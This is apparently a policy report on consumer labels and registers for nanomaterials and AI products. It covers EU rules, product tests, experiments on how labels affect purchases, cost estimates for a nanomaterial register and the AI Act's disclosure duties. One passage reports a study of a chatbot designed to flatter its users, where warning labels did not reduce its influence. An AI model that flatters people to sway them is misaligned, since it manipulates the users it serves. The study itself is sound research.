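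The argument about the threshold is stronger. L'Oréal told AVICENN that it applied a 50 per cent threshold, like the rest of its industry, the Commission and the other member states. A company selling the same cream in 27 countries can fairly complain if only one of them enforces a stricter reading. In AVICENN's measurements, all six cosmetics exceeded the French threshold of 10 per cent, but a children's face paint and a hair relaxer would not exceed 50 per cent. The other four would, because in each of them most particles of at least one pigment were nanoscale. The three foods whose silica was entirely nanoscale would also exceed it.

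Companies also complain that there is no standard method for measuring nanomaterials. This argument was stronger in 2013 than in 2022. AVICENN said that recent equipment had made some of its tests possible, especially on textiles and plastics, which had been too difficult to test three years earlier.

Food companies had asked for a clear definition early on. In March 2014 the European Parliament rejected a Commission text that would have set a 50 per cent threshold for food. NutraIngredients' *Rejected nano labelling law goes back to square one* (2014) quotes a reaction to the vote that predicted "much uncertainty" over what to label. Ten years later the Commission proposed the same threshold again, and the Parliament objected by 388 votes to 188, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)* (2024).

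The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* (2024) cites the consumer groups' tests and attributes the missing labels mainly to poor enforcement. It calls the threshold arbitrary, noting that the EU's food safety authority had suggested considering 10 per cent and that the DGCCRF's practice shows such a limit is workable. However, the rejected regulation would also have replaced "intentionally produced" with "manufactured", which would have defeated McCormick's argument. By blocking it, the Parliament kept both the stricter rule on particle share and the wording that companies use to avoid the rule.

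### How titanium dioxide left food

E171 is the food additive titanium dioxide, which manufacturers used as a white colouring in sweets, icing and chewing gum. In 2017 researchers at INRA, the French agricultural research institute, reported that it crossed the gut wall of animals, entered the blood and reached the liver. They linked it to immune disorders and, in rats, to precancerous lesions. The magazine *60 Millions de consommateurs* tested 18 foods for nanoparticles the same year, and UFC-Que Choisir published its results in January 2018.

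The confectioners' association Confiseurs de France decided to remove E171 before the government acted, explaining in 2018 that companies had to anticipate what consumers expected. France suspended the additive from 1 January 2020 because it might damage DNA. That October the European Parliament objected to a Commission draft that would have allowed E171 if fewer than half of its particles were nanoscale. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission removed E171 from the list of authorised additives by a regulation of 14 January 2022.

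The "nano" label can only have contributed very little, because the products did not carry it. Shoppers who wanted to avoid the additive could look for "E171" or "titanium dioxide" in the ordinary ingredient list, which predated the nano rule and named the additive regardless of particle size.

Product tests mattered more, because without them a confectioner could have replied that the particles in the rat studies had nothing to do with its sweets. The tests also gave campaigners brand names, which probably helps explain why confectioners acted early and why France moved two years before the EU. But a microscope cannot show that a particle is harmful, and both governments and the food safety authority gave toxicological reasons for their decisions.

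UFC-Que Choisir found that the silica (E551) in three foods was entirely nanoscale, compared with 34 per cent of the titanium dioxide in M&M's, and none of the labels disclosed the nanomaterials. Yet silica was still legal when AVICENN found it in infant formula in 2022, which suggests that tests and missing labels were not enough to bring about a ban. The main difference between the two additives was the hazard evidence. Laboratory studies had raised concerns about silica as well, but few had examined long-term exposure to the kind of silica that people eat.

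Toxicology alone did not determine which uses of titanium dioxide were restricted, since the French suspension and the EU ban applied only to food. At the end of 2022, manufacturers could still put it in toothpaste, lipstick and tablets, which people also swallow.

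## Experiments on how labels affect buyers

Few products with nanomaterials carry the word "nano", so researchers learn little by watching shoppers. Most have instead shown groups of people the same product with and without a label and compared their answers. The early experiments were about nanomaterials, and researchers have since run similar ones on AI. A few recent studies cover buyers spending their own money.

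### A sunscreen with and without a label

In *Labeling of Nanotechnology Consumer Products Can Influence Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, Siegrist and Keller (2011) sent a questionnaire to a random sample of households in German-speaking Switzerland, and 1,382 people (47 per cent) returned it. The questionnaire showed a sunscreen with an invented brand name. One randomly assigned group saw a plain bottle, and the other five saw a bottle with a front label stating that the sunscreen contained synthetic nanoparticles. Four of those five also read extra text. Everyone then rated the health risk and the health benefit of regular use from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

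| What the group saw | Average risk rating | Average benefit rating |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.76 | 4.09 |
| Label | 3.27 | 3.89 |
| Label, with a sentence explaining why it was there | 3.32 | 3.57 |
| Label, with text on the dangers of inhaling free particles and the safety of sunscreens | 3.19 | 3.75 |
| Label, with text on the safety of particles in creams | 3.32 | 3.64 |
| Label, with text on the benefits of nano sunscreens | 3.10 | 4.05 |

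The label alone raised the risk rating by 0.51 points, or about 0.37 standard deviations. All five labelled groups rated the risk significantly higher than the unlabelled group did, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Telling people that healthy skin is an effective barrier to the particles did not significantly lower the risk rating. Text on the benefits, longer protection and no white film, brought the benefit rating back to its unlabelled level, but the risk rating remained significantly higher than without a label.

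Respondents may have assumed that nobody would label a harmless ingredient, or the unfamiliar words "synthetic nanoparticles" may have put them off. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Siegrist and Keller measured risk and benefit with one question each, and did not ask whether people would buy the sunscreen. They put the label on the front of the bottle and expected small print on the back, which is closer to what EU law requires, to have a weaker effect.

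Capon, Gillespie and colleagues (2015) suggested in *Comparative analysis of the labelling of nanotechnologies across four stakeholder groups* that the label's size, shape or position might itself have been alarming, and noted that the European cosmetics label had provoked very little public response. The second point is weak because most manufacturers leave out the word "nano", so shoppers have little to respond to.

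### Paying less for nano orange juice

Roosen, Bieberstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Information Choice and Discussion on Consumers’ Willingness-to-Pay*, asked 143 people in Munich what they would pay for a litre of orange juice fortified with vitamin D. Participants answered once before the researchers mentioned nanotechnology, again after a short general text about it, and then after each of three longer texts on health, society and the environment, which gave both good and bad points.

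The short text cut the average price people would pay from about €1.27 to €1.11, or 12 per cent. In the two groups that could choose which longer text to read next, 90 and 79 per cent chose the one on health, and the average price fell by another 12 and 9 cents. A third group had to read about society first, and its average price fell by only 3 cents at that stage. By the end, 63 to 79 per cent of each group would not pay even €0.90, the lowest price on offer.

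The juice did not exist, so participants only said what they would pay. Roosen and colleagues argued that hypothetical answers are biased by about the same amount in every round, which would not affect the differences between rounds. A bigger problem is that no group priced the juice repeatedly without receiving the short text about nanotechnology, so some of the fall in stated prices may reflect people guessing what the researchers expected. The short text was also longer than any label.

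Other studies suggest that the reaction depends on the product and the company. In *Consumer choices for nano-food and nano-packaging in France and Germany*, Bieberstein, Roosen and colleagues (2013) found that the French were more reluctant to accept nano-packaging, while the Germans were more reluctant to accept vitamins added with nanotechnology. In surveys in Canada and Germany, Roosen, Bieberstein and colleagues (2015) found that people who trusted the institutions involved would pay more. They concluded that a compulsory nano label means "bad news" for many consumers, as quoted in FoodNavigator's *Trust is vital before consumers will pay for nanotechnology, finds review* (2015).

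### The words "artificial intelligence"

The best-known early result on AI comes from six experiments that Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published in 2024. According to Washington State University's announcement, *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), they surveyed more than 1,000 American adults about eight categories of products and services, and mentioning AI lowered the intention to buy in all eight. The drop was larger for products that people thought risky, such as cars and medical diagnosis tools. The researchers traced the drop to lower "emotional trust", an intuitive feeling of confidence in the product. The announcement does not report the size of the effect.

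Some experiments compared an AI label with another marketing phrase rather than with no label. Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?* describes an experiment in which one group read about an "AI-powered" television and the other about a "new technology" television. Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that the comparison was between "AI" and "high tech". These alternatives are also advertising, so part of the gap may come from "new technology" attracting buyers. The experiments are good evidence about which term to use in marketing, but weaker evidence about how a compulsory notice would affect a product whose maker would otherwise not mention AI.

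### Kickstarter, Steam and a car site

Since August 2023, Kickstarter, a website where people fund projects in advance, has required creators to disclose their use of AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared the change in funding for AI projects after the rule with the change for all other projects, to remove trends that affected both groups. They estimated that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8 per cent and the number of backers by 23.9 per cent, which implies that the average pledge also fell by about a fifth.

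This is the strongest evidence that disclosing AI can cost a seller real money, but the 39.8 per cent may not all be due to disclosure. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching for keywords. Before the rule, that search would mostly find creators who chose to mention AI. Afterwards it would also find those who had to, so the two sets of projects may differ in quality. Attitudes to AI were also changing in 2023, and any shift that hurt only AI projects would look like an effect of the rule.

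The video game store Steam has required a similar disclosure since January 2024, and its data are plentiful but harder to interpret. Ross Burton of the data company Game Oracle studied 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9 per cent disclosed AI use. Steam does not publish sales, so Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, used the number of reviews in the first month as a stand-in. Games with a disclosure had only slightly fewer reviews overall, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, but about 53 per cent fewer once Burton allowed for publisher, developer experience and type of game.

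Burton calculated that a hidden factor could explain this result away only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22 per cent. A small art budget could plausibly do both. A more basic problem is that the games with a disclosure are also the games made with AI, so the comparison cannot show whether players disliked the notice or the artwork. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found an 11.9-point gap in review scores but did not attribute it to disclosure, because the comparison games were unusually well liked.

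In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) found that words linked to criticism of AI appeared at a rate of 22.3 per cent in negative player reviews of labelled games and 17.2 per cent in those of unlabelled ones. With only 19 unlabelled games in the comparison, the difference was not statistically significant. The word list also included "lazy" and "soulless", which players use about bad games of every kind.

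*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on an Asian car-shopping site that avoids the problem of comparing different products. From November 2024 to August 2025, 152,634 users saw either no summary of customer reviews or one of six versions. Some saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others saw the same kind of summary tagged "AI-Generated". In groups of about 22,000 users each, the tag raised the number of dealer appointments from 1,752 to 2,164 but cut purchases from 70 to 38. When the summary mentioned only strengths, purchases were almost the same with the tag (87) and without it (85).

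The researchers think people took the listed weaknesses more seriously because they believed the AI had read a great many reviews. If so, the tag made the text more credible, which is nearly the opposite of a warning. The purchase result rests on about a hundred cars, and the tag described the summary, not the car, so the result is weak evidence of how buyers would respond to a notice that a car itself contains AI.

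### Cases where the label made little difference

*Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market for games designed by AI or by people. Buyers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI-designed games when they did not know who had designed each game, and 6.0 cents more when they knew. The difference between the two premiums could easily be due to chance. The stakes were small, but the result is evidence against a general dislike of AI products.

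In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. Many participants could not recall afterwards where the picture had come from, which suggests that the label did little to deter or inform them.

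AI can even attract buyers. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people were more willing to buy from a company that used an AI instead of a person to check its moral compliance. In one product category, the average intention to buy was 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the person. The AI checked the company's conduct and was not part of the product, but the result shows that buyers' reactions depend on the job the AI does.

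### Labels that give a reason

In the sunscreen experiment, adding an explanation to the label did not help, as it should have if the bare label alarmed people because they had to guess what it meant. On Kickstarter, however, projects lost less money when their AI disclosures were detailed and credible, and more when they were very upbeat. Wang and Liang tested this in four online experiments by rewriting real disclosures. Detail increased the intention to pledge, partly because it eased suspicions that the creator was exaggerating the role of AI. Upbeat wording had the opposite effect.

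In three studies reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, a "Trustworthy AI" label increased people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them. Such a label is useful only if the audit behind it is sound, which buyers cannot check. The false "non-nano" certificates that suppliers gave cosmetics brands are a reason for caution.

A warning label does not necessarily protect people from the hazard it describes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot designed to flatter them. Some saw no banner, some saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning, such as that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

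### A warning or a right to know

Critics of bare labels argue that people read them as warnings, and that this misleads buyers when nobody has found a hazard. The sunscreen results fit the first claim well. Siegrist and Keller added that some conventional UV filters may interfere with hormones, so a shopper who avoids nano sunscreen might not be any safer.

The second half is harder to prove. When Siegrist and Keller ran the experiment, the hazards of many nanomaterials were unknown, and a buyer who learns that a product contains a little-studied ingredient can reasonably think it somewhat riskier. They accepted that there is no correct level of perceived risk against which to judge the answers. The case for calling the reaction a mistake is stronger for nano sunscreen on healthy skin, where there was reassuring evidence, than for nanomaterials in general.

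Supporters of labels argue that people are entitled to know what they are buying, whether or not anyone has proved it harmful. They need not count a lost sale as an objection, because the buyer may simply have used the information. Capon and colleagues surveyed 1,355 Australian adults by telephone in 2013, and 95 per cent wanted labels on products containing manufactured nanomaterials. Yet 73 per cent said they would be less likely to buy a food with such a label, 55 per cent a cosmetic or sunscreen, and 29 per cent a tennis racket or computer. At least two-thirds therefore wanted labels on nano products and also said they would be less likely to buy labelled food. The survey recorded what people said they would do, and the question mentioned only being less likely to buy.

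In *AI-washing* (2025), people rated companies after learning whether each claimed to use AI and whether it did. A company that falsely denied using AI scored 2.12, compared with 3.39 for one that truthfully denied it. Falsely claiming to use AI had no significant effect. People seem to mind companies hiding their AI use more than falsely claiming it, although American enforcers have so far concentrated on false claims of AI use.

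The experiments show that both positions can be partly correct, since people want the information but also read more into a one-word label than it can support. Most of the Munich participants asked first for health information, which the word "nano" or "AI" on a package does not provide. The experiments do not settle whether there is a right to know, which is a question of values.

### Years of purchases, tired shoppers and changed recipes

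Nearly all these experiments record one answer or one decision. Even on Kickstarter and the car site, researchers saw a single pledge or a rare, expensive purchase. Nobody followed households buying toothpaste or phones for several years, so it is unknown whether people get used to a label or learn from experience that the product does them no harm.

An experiment in which people see one labelled bottle once also can't measure label fatigue, the tendency to stop noticing a label that is everywhere. Even if people keep noticing the label, part of its effect should fade as it becomes more common. Suppose people always rate a labelled product 0.51 points riskier than an unlabelled one, as in the Swiss study. If a share *q* of products carry the label, a labelled product is rated (1 − *q*) × 0.51 points riskier than the average product on the shelf. That is 0.46 points when one product in ten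 has a label, but only 0.05 when nine in ten do.

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, similarly objected that Steam's AI notices "make no sense" because nearly all future games will involve AI, according to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026). Valve, which runs Steam, has since limited the disclosure requirement to AI content that ships with the game, leaving out development tools. Only about a fifth of new games carried the notice in 2025, so researchers cannot yet use Steam to test whether players would stop noticing it if nearly every game had one.

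Experimenters also keep the product the same in every group to isolate the label's effect, so they cannot observe a manufacturer replacing a nanomaterial, switching AI models or removing the AI to avoid the label. These changes could affect safety more than anything shoppers do. A company facing a loss like the one on Kickstarter also has a strong reason to hide its use of AI or describe it vaguely, and an experiment in which the researcher writes the label cannot measure that.

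### Labels for buyers and registers for regulators

These studies all test information shown to buyers, readers or users, and none tests a register, which is meant for officials. Labels and registers are easy to confuse because, according to Capon and colleagues, supporters of nano labels also hope that labels will help researchers and governments track products.

Shoppers never see declarations to R-Nano, so a declaration cannot frighten them away from a sunscreen, and they cannot grow used to declarations when every supplier files one. Evidence that labels reduce sales is therefore no argument against a confidential register of AI products. If the authority published brand names, campaigners or newspapers could turn the register into something closer to a label, and the experiments would become relevant again. The experiments also don't show that a register would work, which depends on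 whether companies report accurately and officials use the reports.

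## Cost estimates and the European Union's decision against a register

A confidential register does not put buyers off, but companies still have to pay to fill it in. From 2009, European politicians and officials argued over whether to create an EU-wide register for nanomaterials. In 2016 the European Commission chose a website instead, and in April 2017 it published its cost estimates and reasoning.

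### From an inventory to a communication problem

In 2008 the Commission maintained that existing law could deal with nanomaterials. The European Parliament disagreed, and in April 2009 it called for a public inventory of the types and uses of nanomaterials on the European market, excluding trade secrets. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory notification, including for finished goods. In July 2012 eleven governments, among them France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, asked for legislation on registration or market surveillance. Eight environment ministers wrote to the Commission again in November 2014.

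According to *The European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials* (2018), an opinion from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, some of these groups wanted a list to let consumers choose, others to trace materials along the supply chain, and others to help officials set priorities. Each purpose requires different data.

The Commission first asked whether an EU register was necessary and what form it should take. It came to see the main problem as poor communication of existing information, not a lack of general knowledge. This change largely determined the outcome, because a website can be used to explain existing information but not to obtain information that companies have never supplied.

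The European Commission had some evidence for its view. Around 80 per cent of the substances that companies declared in France had official numbers indicating they were on sale before 1981, so a register would mostly contain familiar materials. But companies registering chemicals under REACH had only a voluntary box for nanomaterials, and they had ticked it for just 13 substances, compared with the 319 they declared in France in 2014. Consultants matched 171 of the French substances to REACH registrations, so EU officials often had a file on the chemical without knowing that companies were selling it as a nanomaterial.

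### Five options and their costs

The Commission compared five options, and its estimates cover only costs on top of existing law.

| Option | Firms that must file | Cost to firms | Cost to public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | None | None |
| Recommendation: a model register that member states may adopt | Depends on how many adopt it | Depends on how many adopt it | Depends on how many adopt it |
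| Observatory: a website presenting existing information, with some new studies | None | None, apart from answering voluntary enquiries | €800,000 in the first year, then €600,000 a year |
| Register with one yearly notification per substance | 14,720 | €60–145 million in the first year, then €3.9 million a year | €700,000 in the first year, then €450,000 a year, plus €3.3 million a year for national enforcement |
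| Register with one yearly notification per use | 1,617,000 | €5.3 billion in the first year, then €2.5 billion a year | €1.1 million in the first year, then €825,000 a year, plus €160 million a year for national enforcement |

The figures for the substance register come from scaling up the French scheme. The consultants assumed that a manufacturer or importer would notify four substances a year, a distributor eight and a research institute ten, and that an hour of work cost €35. A manufacturer would need 30 hours to understand the law, 10 hours to adapt its databases and 13 hours for each substance, a total of 92 hours, or €3,220, in the first year. Updating the four notifications would then take six hours a year, or €210.

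First-year paperwork for all 14,720 firms is estimated at €45.6 million. The rest of the estimate, €15 million to €100 million, is for measuring particles, at €3,000 to €10,000 per substance. Almost all the uncertainty in the total therefore comes from how many substances companies would have to measure and what each measurement would cost.

The Commission lowered this part of the estimate by assuming that a planned amendment to REACH would already have required many producers to take the measurements. The amendment was still pending when the observatory opened, and the Commission acknowledged that the registers would cost more without it. The consultants counted all manufactured nanomaterials because it is hard to define which ones are intentional, according to RPA's *Transparency of Nanomaterials on the EU Market*, the lead consultancy's page on the project.

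Exempting pigments and dyes would roughly halve the first-year cost of the substance register, whereas exempting research materials would save only about 3 per cent. But the Commission noted that the argument for exempting pigments, that people had used them for decades without serious incidents, also applied to most other categories. Exempting all of those categories would leave an arbitrary set of materials on the register.

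### One pigment under two registers

Suppose a company makes a nanoscale white pigment and sells it to five paint manufacturers, each of which uses it in 40 paints. Each paint manufacturer supplies 20 furniture makers, and each furniture maker uses the paint on 30 models.

In the substance register, the pigment company notifies the pigment once and each paint manufacturer notifies it once, however many paints it sells, for a total of six notifications. The furniture makers file nothing, because dry paint on a chair is not meant to release the pigment. In the use register, the pigment company files once, the paint manufacturers file 200 notifications and the furniture makers file 3,000. Retailers would add more, since this option also covers them.

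The Commission did not try to count products, of which there might be hundreds of millions. It took average costs per firm from the Belgian and Danish governments' estimates for their own registers. At those rates, a paint manufacturer would pay €5,250 in the first year and €1,050 a year after that, and a furniture maker €2,625 and then €1,400. The costs in the example are as follows, if the pigment company pays the same under both registers and each firm in the substance register notifies the usual four substances:

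| | Substance register | Use register |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that file | 6 | 106 |
| First-year cost | €19,320 | €291,970 |
| Yearly cost afterwards | €1,260 | €145,460 |

The furniture maker pays less in its first year than the €3,220 that a firm pays in the substance register, but the total is much higher because about 110 times as many firms across the EU have to file. The gap widens in later years because the pigment company only has to update a tonnage, while a furniture maker has to notify every new model.

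Companies that make or sell complex goods such as cars, refrigerators and furniture account for 71 per cent of the €5.3 billion. Calculations from the Commission's table also show that about €970 million would fall on 1.8 million firms that would check their products and find nothing to report.

Limiting the use register to products that are meant to release nanomaterials would cut the number of firms covered to 53,000. The cost would then be €310 million in the first year and €66 million a year afterwards.

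### What the French and Danish registers cost

The French state spent €250,000 setting up its register and €30,000 a year running it, not counting staff. The EU's cosmetics portal costs an estimated €402,000 a year to run.

To find out what French companies spent, Camboni and colleagues launched an online survey in February 2014 and met companies in Paris that March. Manufacturers and importers had to generate all the technical information specially for 70 per cent of their notifications, and already had what they needed for only 10 per cent. Companies ranked the French register as the second most burdensome law, after REACH, and 52 per cent of the 46 respondents to one question thought it was bad for research.

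These answers probably overstate the lasting burden. Companies with complaints had the most reason to reply, and the survey took place just after the first year, when respondents had borne nearly all the one-off costs. The Commission found no evidence that the French register had hindered trade or driven research abroad, and concluded that an EU register on the French model was unlikely to have major effects on markets. It objected that the benefits were too small to justify the cost, so its verdict on the French model depends on how it valued those benefits.

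The Danish register offers stronger support for the Commission's caution. It cost companies between €2.9 million and €6.6 million, but only about €46,900 of that fell on companies that reported anything. Other companies spent the rest determining that they did not have to report. One question was whether packaging counted as part of a product. If it did, pigments in the printing ink could make almost every consumer article reportable. According to the Danish government's evaluation, some businesses gave up trying to understand the order and ignored it.

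Denmark exempted most products to spare companies trouble, but a company has to study an exemption to know whether it applies. Companies would have the same problem with an AI disclosure duty that had many exceptions.

### The German case for one register

In June 2012 the German Environment Agency proposed a European register of substances, mixtures and those finished products that might release nanomaterials during use or disposal. The agency commissioned a cost study, *Assessment of Impacts of a European Register of Products Containing Nanomaterials* (Hermann, Diesner and colleagues, 2014), which estimated that 37,500 to 58,000 companies would file up to 4.1 million notifications. A company making coatings or inks might have to file up to 610. Substances accounted for less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost, because one substance goes into many mixtures and each mixture into many products.

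The coatings and inks sector would spend an estimated 6.3 to 10.2 million hours on the register over five years, 44 to 50 per cent of the total for all sectors. At the Commission's €35 an hour, the total for all sectors would be roughly €0.4–0.8 billion. The Commission's use register, if limited to products meant to release nanomaterials, would cost an estimated €574 million over the same period and involve a similar number of companies. The two estimates agree well, but the consultancy BiPRO worked on both, so they may share some assumptions.

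The disagreement was therefore less about the price of a limited register than about what to compare it with. Hermann and colleagues compared a single European register with several differing national registers, and found the single one cheaper for companies and less harmful to competition. That is plausible for a company selling in France, Belgium and Denmark. But those were the only EU countries with compulsory registers at the time, and a European register would also have covered companies in the 25 countries without one. It would have cost less than 28 national registers, but probably no less than the three that existed.

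The Commission also argued that differences between national registers could be useful because they might produce complementary information. This argument is weak from the point of view of a company that has to file the same material under three sets of rules.

The agency hoped to save money by reusing data that companies already had to report under other laws. Hermann and colleagues found savings of about 95 per cent for food and 80 per cent for cosmetics, but only 5.5 per cent overall, because the sectors covered by such laws accounted for about 7 per cent of the costs.

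The agency warned in its preface that much of the calculation rested on assumptions. Companies had complained of a heavy burden but would not or could not support this with reliable figures, and many seemed not to know whether their products contained nanomaterials. The agency published the results as a basis for discussion and still concluded that a European register building on existing laws was the best design.

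### Valuing benefits without knowing the hazard

The Commission put the costs in euros and the benefits in plus and minus signs, with "0" for no change. These are its main ratings:

| Criterion | Observatory | Substance register | Use register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and environment | + | +/0 | +/0 |
| Worker safety | + | ++ | ++ |
| Consumer information | ++ | +/0 | + |
| Cost to businesses | 0/- | -/-- | --/--- |
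| Overall efficiency | ++/+ | - | -/-- |

The Commission reasoned that a register records where nanomaterials are but not what they do to the body, so officials would still need toxicity data from elsewhere. It also saw no general sign of unusual toxicity or acute harm and concluded that knowing more precisely who used nanomaterials would reduce harm only slightly.

The first step of this argument is sound, but the second treats a lack of evidence as evidence of low risk. The Commission wrote that only a few studies had looked at long-term effects and that studies of workers tended to be inconclusive. It also feared that raw data could lead people to avoid uses "which are perfectly safe", although for many materials nobody had established that these uses were safe.

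The substance register would pay for itself if *p* × *S* exceeded its cost, where *p* is the probability that one of the registered materials proves seriously harmful within ten years and *S* is the value of the harm that officials would avoid because they could look up where the material was. On the Commission's figures, the register would cost firms and authorities about €130–220 million over ten years. To cover that cost, *p* would have to be at least 13 to 22 per cent if *S* is €1 billion, or 1.3 to 2.2 per cent if *S* is €10 billion.

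The Commission estimated neither *p* nor *S*, and the toxicology available in 2017 would hardly have allowed it to. Its verdict on the substance register is therefore a judgement that *p* × *S* is small. Its verdict on the full use register depends less on the unknown hazard. That register would cost about €30 billion over ten years, so even if a disaster were certain, it would have to prevent more than €30 billion of harm to be worth its cost.

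The Commission had reasons to think that *S* was low. The feared effects were mostly chronic, so being able to withdraw a product within days would matter less. It also believed that REACH would soon cover most of the substances, and that researchers could already identify enough companies for studies of workers' health. The French study of workers supports this last point to some extent, since companies that had to declare their materials could still refuse to take part.

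The strongest reason to think *S* was higher is that many materials were sold in small quantities. About 65 per cent of French notifications were for less than REACH's one-tonne threshold. The Commission accepted that REACH would miss some of these materials but replied that nothing suggested they were riskier than the common ones. That is not very reassuring for materials that few people had studied.

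The low rating for consumer information also depended on the Commission's assumption that product names would stay confidential, which would keep consumers from finding products in either register. The Commission did not assess a version that Hermann and colleagues had recommended, in which each product would carry a notification number that buyers could look up. That would have made the register more useful to consumers, though the number might also have worked as a warning label and reduced sales.

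Consultants for the Belgian government had faced the same difficulty in 2013. They could quantify the costs of creating a register, but thought that some consequences of doing nothing, such as public distrust, were better judged politically.

### The decision and its critics

The Commission announced in March 2016 that it had chosen the observatory, and presented it to interested groups in Brussels on 25 April. It argued that an observatory was the cheapest way to give people clear information, needed no new law, and could draw on studies of hazards as well as sales data. Most industry respondents to the Commission's 2014 consultation had supported the idea.

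BEUC and environmental groups objected in a joint statement, *Civil society demands action, not words, on nanotechnology* (2016), that the Commission had decided before it finished the impact assessment. They were right about the order, since the final version came out thirteen months after the announcement. However, the Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, had seen a draft and in February 2016 had asked for a clearer account of the problem and better evidence of what each option would add. The Commission then expanded its description of the observatory and its explanation of the observatory's advantages over a register. This gave the critics grounds to suspect that the Commission had written the analysis to fit the decision, though it doesn't prove that it did.

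Sylvia Maurer of BEUC accused the Commission of shifting the costs from industry to society, along with the risks. According to *Nanomaterials* (2016), an article by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, the European Trade Union Confederation complained that the observatory would neither protect workers nor make nanomaterials traceable. It pointed out that the Parliament and many governments had asked for more, and that one European register would be easier for industry than several national ones.

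The main objection was that the observatory would gather no new data. The Commission had planned some market studies and literature reviews, at an initial €200,000 a year, but companies would not have to answer any questions. RIVM saw an advantage in having the scattered information in one place and in plain language, but warned that the observatory could be no better than its sources. REACH, one of the most important, uses broad categories such as "coatings" and does not identify individual products.

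### The observatory since 2017

The European Chemicals Agency opened the website of the European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials (EUON) in June 2017 and still runs it. Two rounds of evaluation partly test the forecasts. In July 2019, evaluators recommended publishing new information more often and keeping it up to date, according to JD Supra's *Mid-Term Evaluation of EUON Includes Recommendations to Increase Its Effectiveness*.

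The consultancy WSP carried out the second interim evaluation, which the agency published in December 2024. WSP recommended that the observatory reach a wider audience, including the general public, and provide more information on markets and uses, such as products that may contain nanomaterials (Bergeson and Hutton, 2024, *ECHA Publishes Second Interim Evaluation of EUON*).

The Commission had rated the observatory highest on consumer information, with a double plus, and had rated the substance register close to zero on the same criterion. Seven years after the launch, evaluators were still recommending that the observatory reach a wider public and provide more information about products. The Commission had itself predicted that consumers with no prior interest would be hard to reach. The double plus now looks generous, although the recommendations don't show that the website is useless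 to its current readers, and the evaluation did not compare it with a register.

The observatory continues to commission research. *EUON Publishes Study on Nanomaterial Applications for Agriculture* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2024) describes a review that started from 3,052 database documents. *EUON Publishes Report on Nano-Enabled Textiles* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) describes a market report from December 2025. The farming review covers hazards and benefits, which the French register does not, but it relies on published literature, whereas the French authorities have suppliers' declarations.

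The website may soon be moved into the EU's common data platform. WSP advised the agency to make sure the website keeps its key functions after the move and users can still easily separate nanomaterials from other chemicals.

The forecasts about national registers have proved more accurate. In 2017 the Commission knew of only one more member state, Sweden, that was considering a compulsory scheme. Sweden went ahead, and the French, Belgian, Danish and Norwegian registers continued. Europe therefore still has the patchwork that governments wanted to avoid, though it has not spread across the continent. The rules still differ between countries. RIVM gave Norway's reporting threshold as 100 kilograms a year, a thousand times the French and Belgian threshold, and expected Sweden to follow Norway.

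The agency planned to draw on these registers for the observatory. Some of the data for the EU's cheapest option would therefore come from companies that must report under national laws, and the €600,000 a year does not include what those companies spend on reporting.

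## Disclosure duties and registers for AI products

The European Union chose not to register nanomaterials, but its 2024 AI Act includes a register of AI systems. Companies will have to file entries, but the rules leave out nearly all consumer products. Buyers of a talking doll, for example, rely instead on Article 50 of the Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

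The Act's disclosure duties differ in which companies must disclose and whom they must inform. A provider is a company that sells an AI system under its own name, and a deployer is a company that uses one in its work.

| Duty | Who must act | Who gets the information | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | Provider | The user, by the first interaction | 2 August 2026 |
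| Hidden mark in AI-made content | Provider | Software that looks for the mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Visible label on deepfakes and some published text | Deployer | The audience | 2 August 2026 |
| Registration of high-risk systems | Provider | Authorities and the public, except for police, migration and border systems | In doubt |

### Telling users that they are dealing with AI

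The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets Article 50, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission takes the notice duty to cover systems that can exchange information or actions directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants and robotic pets. It excludes spam filters, translation tools, face-recognition locks and recommendation systems, so a television manufacturer need not tell anyone that AI picks the programmes on the home screen.

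A provider can also skip the notice if the interaction with AI is obvious. The Commission wants providers to use this exception only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. It accepts the exception for AI that only helps to run a home appliance, but rejects it for a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

The appliance example does not fit well with the Commission's instruction to protect children and others who may not recognise AI, because they also live with washing machines. The example makes sense only because people don't mistake a washing machine for a person. Article 50 is meant to stop people from confusing machines with humans, so it does little for a shopper who knows the product is a machine and wants to know whether it contains AI.

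The provider must tell people that they are dealing with AI, but need not name the model or its developer. According to the Commission, a line in the terms and conditions is insufficient, and so is a bare technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models). One prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders for children or users of AI companions. The Commission also worries about "banner blindness", or label fatigue.

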